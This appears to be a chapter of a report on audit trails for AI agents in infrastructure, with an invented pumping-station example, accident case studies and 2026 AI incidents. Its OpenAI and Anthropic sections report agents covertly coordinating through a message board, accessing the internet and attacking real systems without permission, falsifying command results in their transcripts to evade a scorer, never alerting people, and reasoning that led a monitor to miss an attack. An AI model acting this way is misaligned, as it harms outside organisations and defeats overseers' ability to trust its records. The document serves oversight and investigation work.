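Even a complete log can lack information that a reviewer needs. Nian and colleagues set out five properties of an auditable system. An auditor must be able to recover each action, see the events around it (such as refusals and retries), decide whether it complied with policy, trace who or what was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the record.

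They also show that a missing field can make a policy impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the pumping station's entries lack approval times, for example, no reviewer can tell from them whether operators approved changes before they took effect.

*Agent Flight Recorder* gives eight fields for a log entry. The table applies them to the pumping station and suggests a source for each, so that the AI supplies as few facts about itself as possible.

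| Field | Example | Suitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | Lower Station 7 wet-well set point from 2.40 to 1.80 m | AI supervisor |
| Policy checks | Range, step and daily change passed, with rules version | Checking software |
| Human approval | Badge 118, 02:09:41, for exactly 1.80 m | Control room's authorisation server |
| Execution | `06 00 28 00 B4`, sent 02:10:04 | Command gateway |
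| Effects | Controller read back 1.80 m; later tank levels | Command gateway and sensor |
| Sources of information | Weather warning and level reading, with times and fingerprints | Software that assembles the AI's inputs |
| Software versions | AI supervisor 3.2, gateway and register map versions | System that installs updates |
| Delegation | Which agent asked for the action, and under what authority | Both agents' logs |

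Each entry also needs a sequence number, the previous entry's fingerprint and an identifier shared by all the records of one action. Without that identifier, a reviewer has to match approvals to commands by time, which is unreliable when changes happen close together. The details of the action are just as important. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. The equivalent at the station would be an entry that read "set point changed" without giving the new level.

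*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording changes to an agent's memory as well as its commands, including when software condenses the memory or restores an earlier version. If a supervisor wrongly stored a note that the standby pump was out of service, the note could affect its decisions for weeks, and a log of commands would not show why it made them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because, they argue, its form varies between suppliers, it may contain private information, and suppliers' contracts may prohibit logging it. If the contract allows it, an owner could store the reasoning separately and put its fingerprint in the log entry. Investigators could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the reasoning, but they could not confirm that it was true.

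### Testing an owner's claims about its log

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The table gives three claims organisations commonly make and the evidence Zhao asks for in support of each.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
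|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged" | Each action, with its details, matches an independent record that all such actions must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and chain match keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; the log matches a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
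| "A person approves every external transmission" | A separate authorisation server holds a person's approval covering each action and its details, valid when the action ran | What the person understood |

The pumping station's owner might claim that an operator approves every set-point change. To make this claim auditable, the owner could state that every write from the AI's gateway to register 41 in November 2026 was covered by an approval that the authorisation server had already recorded, and that each approval named the station and the permitted value. An auditor could then compare the changes in the gateway's log with the approvals in the server's log.

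The auditor can then find the claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. A single write without a matching approval contradicts the claim, provided that the server's log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the gateway captured every write and that each one had a valid approval. If the server lost an hour of its log, the auditor cannot tell whether the writes that depend on that hour were approved, and should report the lost records as a separate failing.

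A click on "approve" in the AI's own chat window would not be enough, because the AI's software writes that record and could invent it. The approval must also cover the actual value, so permission for 1.80 metres doesn't authorise 1.60. One approval can cover several actions, such as setting any level from 1.60 to 2.20 metres during a storm, and software can check every later command against it.

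Zhao's example uses constructed records, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors who follow the method reach more accurate verdicts. A plant could test this by deleting known entries from a copy of its log and counting how often auditors correctly answer "contradicted" or "undecidable".

### Grid-study agents

The electricity sector has built agents with traceable steps for planning studies rather than live control. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a prototype at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid. The prototype connects a language model to RTE's simulation software through 34 tools that load a network, change it, calculate power flows and test what happens if a line fails.

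In the proposed workflow, a planning agent breaks an engineer's question into steps, the engineer approves the plan, and other agents run the simulations. The software keeps the network model and earlier results between steps. It can export the study as a standalone program, so an expert can rerun the calculations without the language model and compare the results. This gives an auditor much more to check than a readable summary would, although the program does not show why the agent chose one scenario over another.

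In preliminary tests on standard networks and full-size models of RTE's grid, an agent completed a multi-step study of line failures. Picault and Goubet have not yet published success rates, and they list making long studies reliable, recovering from errors and controlling access among the problems to solve before operational use. The agents change a simulated network and have no tools for operating real equipment, though an error might still mislead an engineer.

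Other work in the field is also far from live control. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) presents four applications: power-system studies, substation lighting design, lists of materials for engineering bids and pricing at battery-swapping stations. Logs from such work can show whether an agent's calculations are reproducible, but not whether logging keeps up with a real plant or whether an operator can stop a bad command in time.

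### Delay and storage

The published measurements suggest that logging itself adds little overhead. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a software gate that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, can hold a call for a person's approval, and writes a signed, chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's command sign a receipt for it, which the agent cannot forge without the service's key. At the pumping station, the controller could in principle issue the receipts, but older controllers that accept unauthenticated Modbus messages would need a gateway to sign receipts on their behalf.

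| Prototype | Median delay per action | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, tested by Nian and colleagues | 8.3 milliseconds | Not reported |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | 0.05 milliseconds | 512 bytes per event |
| *Notarized Agents* | 0.45 milliseconds | 467 bytes per receipt |
| Outside record in *Hearsay* | Not reported | 1.08 to 2.78 times the size of the agent's logs |

A delay of 8.3 milliseconds makes no practical difference to a supervisor that acts every five minutes, but it could disrupt a local control loop that runs every few milliseconds. Some delays are also longer than the median. One in a hundred calls through Aegis took more than 23 milliseconds, and *Agent Flight Recorder* sometimes needed about 30 milliseconds to sign a checkpoint, although it could do this in the background. Figuera's measurement excludes the time it takes to send a receipt to an outside log.

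At 512 bytes per event, the log of a supervisor that makes 288 decisions a day would take up about 54 megabytes a year, and the log of a grid control signal sent every four seconds would take up about 4 gigabytes. Full reasoning traces, network captures and copies of the model's inputs could take far more space, so they are likely to account for most of the storage cost.

These prototypes ran on ordinary computers with office tasks, coding tasks or simulated events, and much of the evidence comes from the developers' own tools. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. This suggests that the projects are poor foundations for trustworthy logs, although the scan did not measure the logs. The group has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

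### Keeping plant data secret

A detailed log could help an attacker, because it shows the plant's limits, equipment addresses, staff routines and the AI's responses to unusual readings. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore encrypts the content of each event with a separate key and builds the chain from fingerprints. The owner can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can verify those events without being able to read the rest.

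Fingerprints alone do not hide simple values. At the pumping station, an attacker who knew everything in an entry except the new level could compute the fingerprint for each of the 181 permitted settings and see which one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each entry before computing the fingerprint.

Owners may also have to delete data once a legal retention period ends. *aiAuthZ* erases an entry's encrypted content but keeps its fingerprint and the outcome of the decision, so a chain designed to reveal deletions can still be verified. It also records the erasure as a new entry. Investigators can no longer read the erased details, so owners should preserve the content of any entry connected with an unresolved fault.

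Independent records can also expose confidential data. Dai and colleagues checked their outside record against the model supplier's stored copies of 708 calls and found an exact match. Such copies can protect an investigator from an owner who rewrites its own records, but they also give another company plant data. Figuera's design encrypts receipts so that only the agent's owner can read them, but it publishes them in a log that reveals which service signed each one. For infrastructure, a private log with checkpoints held by the regulator would reveal less.

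### One trail across several suppliers

A pumping station might buy its forecasting agent from one supplier and its pump supervisor from another. Even if each company kept a perfect log of its own system, it could be that nobody could trace a decision from the weather warning to the pump command. Nian and colleagues describe combining such partial records as an open problem, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves trails with several writers to future research.

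*Agent Flight Recorder* offers a partial solution. When one agent asks another to act, the second agent's log entry contains the fingerprint of the request in the first agent's log. If the forecasting supplier later altered the forecast in its log, the fingerprint in the pump supervisor's log would no longer match. But a fingerprint cannot replace a log that the supplier has lost or refuses to release. The owner's contracts therefore need to guarantee access to the original records and specify shared identifiers, synchronised clocks and common names for equipment.

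Signed receipts have a similar limitation. The set can be incomplete even if each receipt is genuine, because the log that stores them might return only ten of twenty. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. Figuera also reports that no services had adopted the design by May 2026, and that they had little incentive to adopt it.

### Machine logs with a readable display

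Structured machine logs with a readable display can give most of the benefits claimed for making AI communicate in natural language. A fixed template gives operators familiar terms and lets outsiders check the entries. The record also stays readable without the supplier, provided the owner keeps the register map and the template. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches in tests with operators or investigators.

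Structured fields make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for a particular safety check in a simulated incident. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one. They used their own queries and a basic log, so the advantage over a mature audit system may be smaller.

A language model can also make machine logs easier to read after the event. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes an agent for virtual power plants, which coordinate many small energy sources. The agent reads logs from plant devices and writes a report that names a suspected attack, cites the supporting log entries and recommends a response. It cannot carry out the response, and human auditors make the final decision. The agent's input lists the types of attack to consider, so an investigator should still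 look for other explanations.

The display should link to the original entry, because a template with an outdated register map could produce a clear description of the wrong change. The software should therefore sign the machine record and log the versions of the template and the map, so that an investigator can reproduce what the operator saw.

Natural language is still useful when the reviewer needs to know what the model considered or why two agents disagreed. A display cannot show a reason that no system recorded, and a template cannot translate hidden states exchanged between models. For those exchanges, the owner would have to require the agents to produce text and treat it as an unverified account.

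## What records showed, and missed, in past accidents and AI incidents

Even a complete log can't prevent a failure unless somebody reads it in time. Official investigations describe what happened to the records in real failures. Four of the six cases below concern a power plant, two electricity grids and a trading firm, and none began with AI. In the other two, AI agents broke into computer systems during tests but were not controlling any physical process.

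### Three Mile Island, 1979

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close, so cooling water escaped from the reactor. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and it published its report, *The Need for Change*, that October.

The control room had panel lights, paper charts and a computer that printed each alarm with its time. The operators could read all of these, but one light misled them into thinking that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close.

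More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The alarm printer fell more than two and a half hours behind events, and at one point it jammed and lost information. Any printer that is slower than the alarms will fall steadily further behind. If alarms arrive at a rate *a* and the printer handles them at a lower rate *p*, an alarm that arrives *t* hours into the flood waits

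(*a*/*p* − 1) × *t*

hours before it is on paper. At twice the printer's speed, an alarm that arrives after two hours waits another two.

The same arithmetic applies to an operator who reviews an AI system's proposals. If 12 arrive each hour and the operator can check only 10, the operator will be 1.6 hours behind by the end of an eight-hour shift. If the AI waits for approval, its changes will come too late for the conditions they were meant to address. If it doesn't wait, the operator will be reading about changes that have already happened.

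The crew had too much information and also misinterpreted some of it. The high temperature in the valve's drain pipe suggested that the valve was open, but they attributed it to a leak they already knew about. They did not close a backup valve until 6:22, more than two hours after the accident began, when the reactor core was already badly damaged.

Investigators could still reconstruct much of the sequence from the surviving printout, the paper charts and data from a separate recorder. The recorder had been installed for start-up tests, stored plant measurements every few seconds and did not depend on the printer.

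The commission also found that the industry had not acted on a warning caught by routine review. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and suffered no damage. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer who had read and understood the record urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company did not, and the lesson never reached the people who needed it.

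### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. A joint task force of the two governments published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* in 2004.

FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid in the area, had software that logged events and alerted operators to them. Shortly after 14:14, the software stopped doing both. No alarm alerted the operators to this failure, so the lack of alarms made the grid appear normal. When a server failed, an automatic message went to the company's computer staff, who restarted it but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

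Other people had information that FirstEnergy's operators lacked. A neighbouring company telephoned about a fault on a line connecting the two grids, but the operators had seen no alarm for it and did not act on the call. Three major lines then failed between 15:05 and 15:41, and the uncontrolled collapse began at about 16:06. For most of that time, the operators did not know they needed to act. According to the task force, cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the collapse began could have prevented it.

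A log of an AI system's actions can fail in the same way, because an empty log may mean that the AI did nothing or that the logging stopped. To distinguish the two, the logging software can write a short entry every minute, even when the AI does nothing, and a separate device can raise an alarm when an entry is missing.

After the blackout, investigators had thousands of records from many companies, but some recorders were not synchronised to the national time standard, which made checking the order of events slow and sometimes difficult. The task force recommended synchronised recorders, and later reliability standards addressed synchronisation.

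A small clock error can reverse the order of events in a log. At the invented pumping station, an operator approved the new tank level at 02:09:41, and the command went out at 02:10:04. If the approval server's clock had been 30 seconds fast, it would have recorded the approval at 02:10:11, and an auditor would have concluded that the AI acted before the operator approved the change.

### Knight Capital, 2012

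An automated system at Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, failed after producing an accurate warning in words. The firm did not itself provide an essential service. The official account is an order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in October 2013.

On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of Knight's eight order-routing servers was still running old code because a technician had not copied the new version to it. From about 8:01, an internal system sent emails that named the order router and an error involving Power Peg, the disused function that would cause the losses. A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30.

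Nobody acted on the messages, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read as they arrived. The router sent millions of unintended orders in the 45 minutes after the market opened, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The emails did not help during the failure either. Staff trying to fix it removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made the problem worse. Another screen showed the firm's positions, but it raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

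Afterwards, the SEC could trace the failure to a single server and count the orders, trades and ignored messages. The 97 emails that Knight had not acted on that morning were strong evidence that it had missed an opportunity. An owner who sends an AI system's readable warnings to a shared mailbox could repeat Knight's mistake. Each kind of warning needs a named person who must respond to it and has the authority to stop the system.

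### The Iberian blackout, 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. A panel of 45 experts from grid companies and regulators investigated the blackout. The panel relied on data from generating units, large electricity users and the operators of transmission and distribution grids, according to *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid companies.

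These records therefore had many owners, and nobody could read all of them while the failure was developing. ENTSO-E (2026), in its summary of the final report, describes fast rises in voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting. This final collapse took seconds, which left no time to read records, and only automatic protection could have acted. Operators had, however, responded to unusual oscillations on the grid in the half hour before.

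After almost eleven months, the panel investigating the blackout in Spain and Portugal still could not identify why some generating units had disconnected beforehand, because fault recordings were missing or had never existed. A fault recording stores rapid electrical measurements around a disturbance. Without one, investigators may be unable to tell whether a plant disconnected because conditions had passed its permitted limits or because its protection acted too soon. *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), by the Australian electricity market site WattClarity, quotes the panel's final report on the missing data and therefore questions how complete the panel's diagram of root causes can be.

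The trade site Digital Substation reports a similar gap in data on the grid itself. Too few places had phasor measurement units, which take precisely synchronised measurements, so the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse.

To fill these gaps, the investigators needed fast, synchronised measurements, which people can read only after software has plotted them. A readable account of each plant's decisions would not have replaced those measurements. If AI systems come to control generating plants, an owner who kept the systems' messages but not the electrical recordings would leave a future panel without the measurements it needed.

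### OpenAI's agents, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by running tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal software store, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, investigated with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

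OpenAI had a transcript of each agent's actions and reasoning, and the agents' message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The messages used ordinary letters and mostly English words, but they were hard to follow. The first one on the main board read:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The agent was asking for ideas because the software flaw in its task seemed impossible to exploit. "No consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the faulty code's output. A trained reader could not have worked this out from the message alone, so although the message was text, it did not meet the definition of a readable record used for infrastructure logs.

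OpenAI's staff could open the transcripts, but nobody was reading them as the attack developed. The company already used software to monitor its models' reasoning, but mainly when employees used the models for coding and less for research work such as these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the report's main findings that the company was unaware of the attack. Yet OpenAI's chronology shows that employees had seen earlier signs.

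| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | None recorded |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team observes message-board activity and disallowed access around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents' network activity | Staff trace it to a test whose agents are using a message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
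| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the software store unavailable | Staff find signs of a break-in and take the store offline |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | None recorded |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raises another alert | Staff stop the tests and link the activity to Hugging Face |

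Hugging Face had itself found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

By late June, some staff had evidence of the message board and understood what it was. The failure was in the decision that followed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate how significant the messages were, and some early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

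OpenAI also says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this judgement with hindsight and does not say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since the one on 27 June did not stop the test. It may matter more that staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

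No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A simple count during routine review would have suggested that impossible tasks were driving agents to look for ways around the rules.

### What OpenAI's transcripts could establish

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' original reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 238 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

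The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the material. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Its analyses contained errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol's summaries also tended to reflect the viewpoint of whichever agent they described, so they may have been too charitable.

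The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those times to reconstruct the sequence of events. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To test for missing records, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that these covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity because many had gaps.

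This comparison used two records, neither of which was fully secure. Agents had gained administrator access to the message store by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

In at least 96 transcripts, or just over 7 per cent, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding, since it says that no tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two reports may be referring to different logs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

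The agents' reasoning was most valuable as evidence of motive. From the actions alone, an investigator might have concluded that the agents were falsifying records to deceive people. Their reasoning indicated that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. Without the reasoning, it would have been very hard to discover that the agents were taking great risks to evade a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

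Software labelled every motive it could find in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
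| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The numbers are also based on what the agents wrote, which may differ from what caused their behavior. To test whether it did, the investigators would have had to rerun the main model under altered conditions, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Shutting down a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it can also make some evidence unavailable.

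The agents also admitted many times in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. An owner therefore cannot assume that one AI agent will report another's misconduct, even when it recognises the misconduct.

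OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the other one. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

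### Anthropic's models, 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

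Anthropic had full transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, but neither it nor the partner that built the tests noticed the problem at the time. Both could have examined the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July, one day after it began looking, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

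Someone reading the logs live would have had time to intervene. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September. One model, Mythos 5, wrote at its 81st action that a website seemed to be on the real internet. At the next action it wrote that its plan would be unacceptable if this were true, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It did not publish its harmful software until about its 1,400th action. Anthropic acknowledged in its July account that live monitoring of the logs would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

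The search covered 141,006 test runs, but the method for selecting them missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, among the missed runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An auditor who is told that a search found nothing should therefore ask which records it left out.

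The transcripts were much stronger evidence of what the models did than of why they did it. In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It based this explanation on what the models had written. In September, the company said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness instead.

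Researchers tested the stated reasons by replaying parts of the incidents. During the original run, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. When the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to be real.

The researchers also edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added stronger signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without them. If a belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its behaviour, the added signs should have made it go ahead less often. An unambiguous statement that the system was real did stop the original plan, although in 22 per cent of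 those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

Questioning the model afterwards was less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Investigators who question a model about its own log should therefore vary the wording and who the model is told will read the exchange, and treat any single answer with caution.

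The July account described an internal research model that stopped its attack once it recognised a real company. Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign, but when researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The transcript was accurate, but the outcome it recorded may have been lucky.

These experiments are limited because edited transcripts cannot fully reproduce the original conditions, other models graded many of the results, and Anthropic was assessing its own products. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

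### When reasoning misled the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether a monitoring model that reads transcripts afterwards would have caught the incidents. For two incidents, Anthropic compared what the monitor flagged with and without access to the reasoning.

| Model in the incident | Monitor saw reasoning and actions | Monitor saw actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions |
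| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, probably because the model wrote that it had caused harm | Flagged nothing |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |

Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to treat its actions as harmless. In the other incident, the model's own words revealed harm that its actions alone did not show. An owner who gives the monitor only the record with the model's words, or only the record without them, could therefore miss one of these kinds of incident. It would be safer to run the monitor on both versions and send an entry to a person if either raises an alarm, although this would increase the number of false alarms.

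Three incidents are too few to show how often reasoning helps or misleads a monitor. The comparison is still unusually informative because it changed only the record of each incident.

### What case reports cannot show

Investigators write reports about failures but rarely about the times an operator read an entry and refused a bad command. Suppose dangerous faults arise 1,000 times and people who read the records stop 990 of them. The other 10 become accidents, and in each one an investigator finds a warning that nobody used. Someone who read only those 10 reports would conclude that warnings never work, even though they worked 99 per cent of the time in this example.

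Hindsight adds to the distortion. Knight's 97 emails stand out because readers now know which fault mattered. To judge whether staff should have noticed them, an investigator would also need to know how many similar messages staff received on days when nothing went wrong.

The reports also don't show how the same event would have unfolded with a different interface. Nobody can rerun the blackout of 14 August 2003 with working alarms, or the Iberian blackout with readable messages between power plants. Simulators can replay recorded faults with different displays, but participants would know that no real power supply was at risk.

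None of the six cases involved a language model controlling essential services. The infrastructure failures show how people and organisations handled records under pressure, and the AI incidents show how models behaved and what they wrote in computer security tests. An AI supervisor that changes tank levels would have fewer tools, narrower limits and a different task, so the rates of misconduct and false reporting in those tests cannot be assumed to apply to it.

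## What audits and surveys find in AI systems now in use

Accident reports cover only the rare occasions when something went wrong. Evidence about normal operation comes from companies that describe their own systems, regulators that keep most details of their audits secret, and surveys in which developers report their own practices.

### What AI does in infrastructure today

Forecasts are the easiest AI output to audit, because auditors can soon check each one against what happened. In 2019, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind described a model that predicted the output of 700 megawatts of wind farms in the central United States 36 hours ahead. It also recommended how much power to commit to the grid for each hour of the next day. An auditor can compare such forecasts with the power the turbines delivered without knowing how the model made them.

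Maintenance advice is harder to score. Con Edison, New York City's electricity company, worked with Columbia University researchers on models that ranked underground cables and manholes by risk of failure, to help engineers decide where to work first. If a crew replaces a top-ranked cable, nobody will learn when it would have failed. The owner therefore needs to record the old cable's condition as well as its rank.

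Assistants for operators mostly read and summarise. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would test Genie, an assistant from the software company OATI. Its engineers were scanning perhaps 200 or 300 reports of planned outages and entering the relevant ones into software that calculates the effect on the grid. An assistant could do harm by leaving out a relevant report, because an engineer who saw only its summary would not notice. A useful log would list every report the assistant received, so that a reviewer could check a sample of those it left out.

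AI already controls the cooling in some data centres directly. Google's system first recommended changes, which operators carried out by hand. In 2018, the company said that operators had found this too much work, and that the AI now sent its own instructions. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and operators could take over at any time.

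Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent, but this is the company's own figure and is not evidence of whether anyone reads the log. It is more useful to know that Google removed human approval because operators found the work too heavy.

### The federal audits of 2026

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) audits companies on the high-voltage grid for compliance with the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cyber-security standards, and publishes an anonymized summary of the lessons. The lessons in *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) concerned small energy sources, outside suppliers and cloud services. None concerned AI, but one of the three lessons in the report that FERC staff released on 13 October 2026 did.

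The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describes the new report on audits of several companies during the year to 30 September 2026. FERC staff carried out the audits with staff from NERC and its regional bodies. Most of what the companies had in place met the mandatory requirements of the CIP standards. The auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the standards cover. The companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access.

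FERC's finding about "embedded" AI concerns general-purpose assistants rather than AI that operates the grid. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* gives FERC's examples as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The lesson concerns the access these assistants give to grid control systems and to confidential information about those systems.

Access matters for an audit trail because an assistant may work through an employee's account. If the assistant opened a confidential substation diagram, the log might show only the employee's name, leaving the same uncertainty about who acted as the shared email account in Zhao's example.

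Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes a similar problem in May 2026 at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages, which outside researchers attributed to AI agents. It said it could not determine from its evidence whether agents had created or published them. A company could establish this more easily within its own systems if each AI tool had its own account, like the supervisor at the invented pumping station.

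Nobody outside the audits can calculate how common poor control is, because "generally controlled" could describe nine companies in ten or six in ten. The report also does not identify the companies. This is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses at named grid companies would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking next year whether the same companies have improved.

The audits also tested compliance with security rules, not the quality of an AI system's advice. A company could authorise an assistant correctly, record every file it opened and pass the audit even if the assistant gave operators bad summaries.

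Another of the 2026 lessons could apply to AI, although it was not about AI. Auditors found affiliates and contractors controlling several companies' generators from one place. Each company had rated its own systems as low impact, although together the generators met the criteria for medium impact. The same could happen if one supplier's AI supervisor ran pumps for forty small water companies. Each owner's log would show a few modest changes, and nobody would have a record of the supervisor's changes across all forty companies.

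### New York's inventory

In *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, Walton (2026) reports that state regulators see new risks for critical infrastructure in the growing use of AI. The first stage of the proceeding, described as an audit in the headline, consists of self-reports by the utilities.

According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, on 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water companies, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. For each use, they must describe the system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. In a second filing, they must disclose their policies for governing AI, including how they test a system before use, verify its output and override it.

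Both filings were due on 16 November unless the Commission's secretary granted more time. Dennis Dibari, the official who presented the order, called it "step zero". The Commission's chair, Rory Christian, said utilities would file reports twice a year, but the order requires only the first two filings.

The inventory should show where AI is in use, which outsiders mostly cannot find out today, but it may show less about oversight. Two water companies could both write that an operator approves every change, even if one operator receives four proposals in a shift and the other receives 96. To tell them apart, the Commission would need to ask how many proposals each operator receives, how long they spend on each, how many they refuse and who reads the log afterwards. It could then compare the answers with a sample of the logs.

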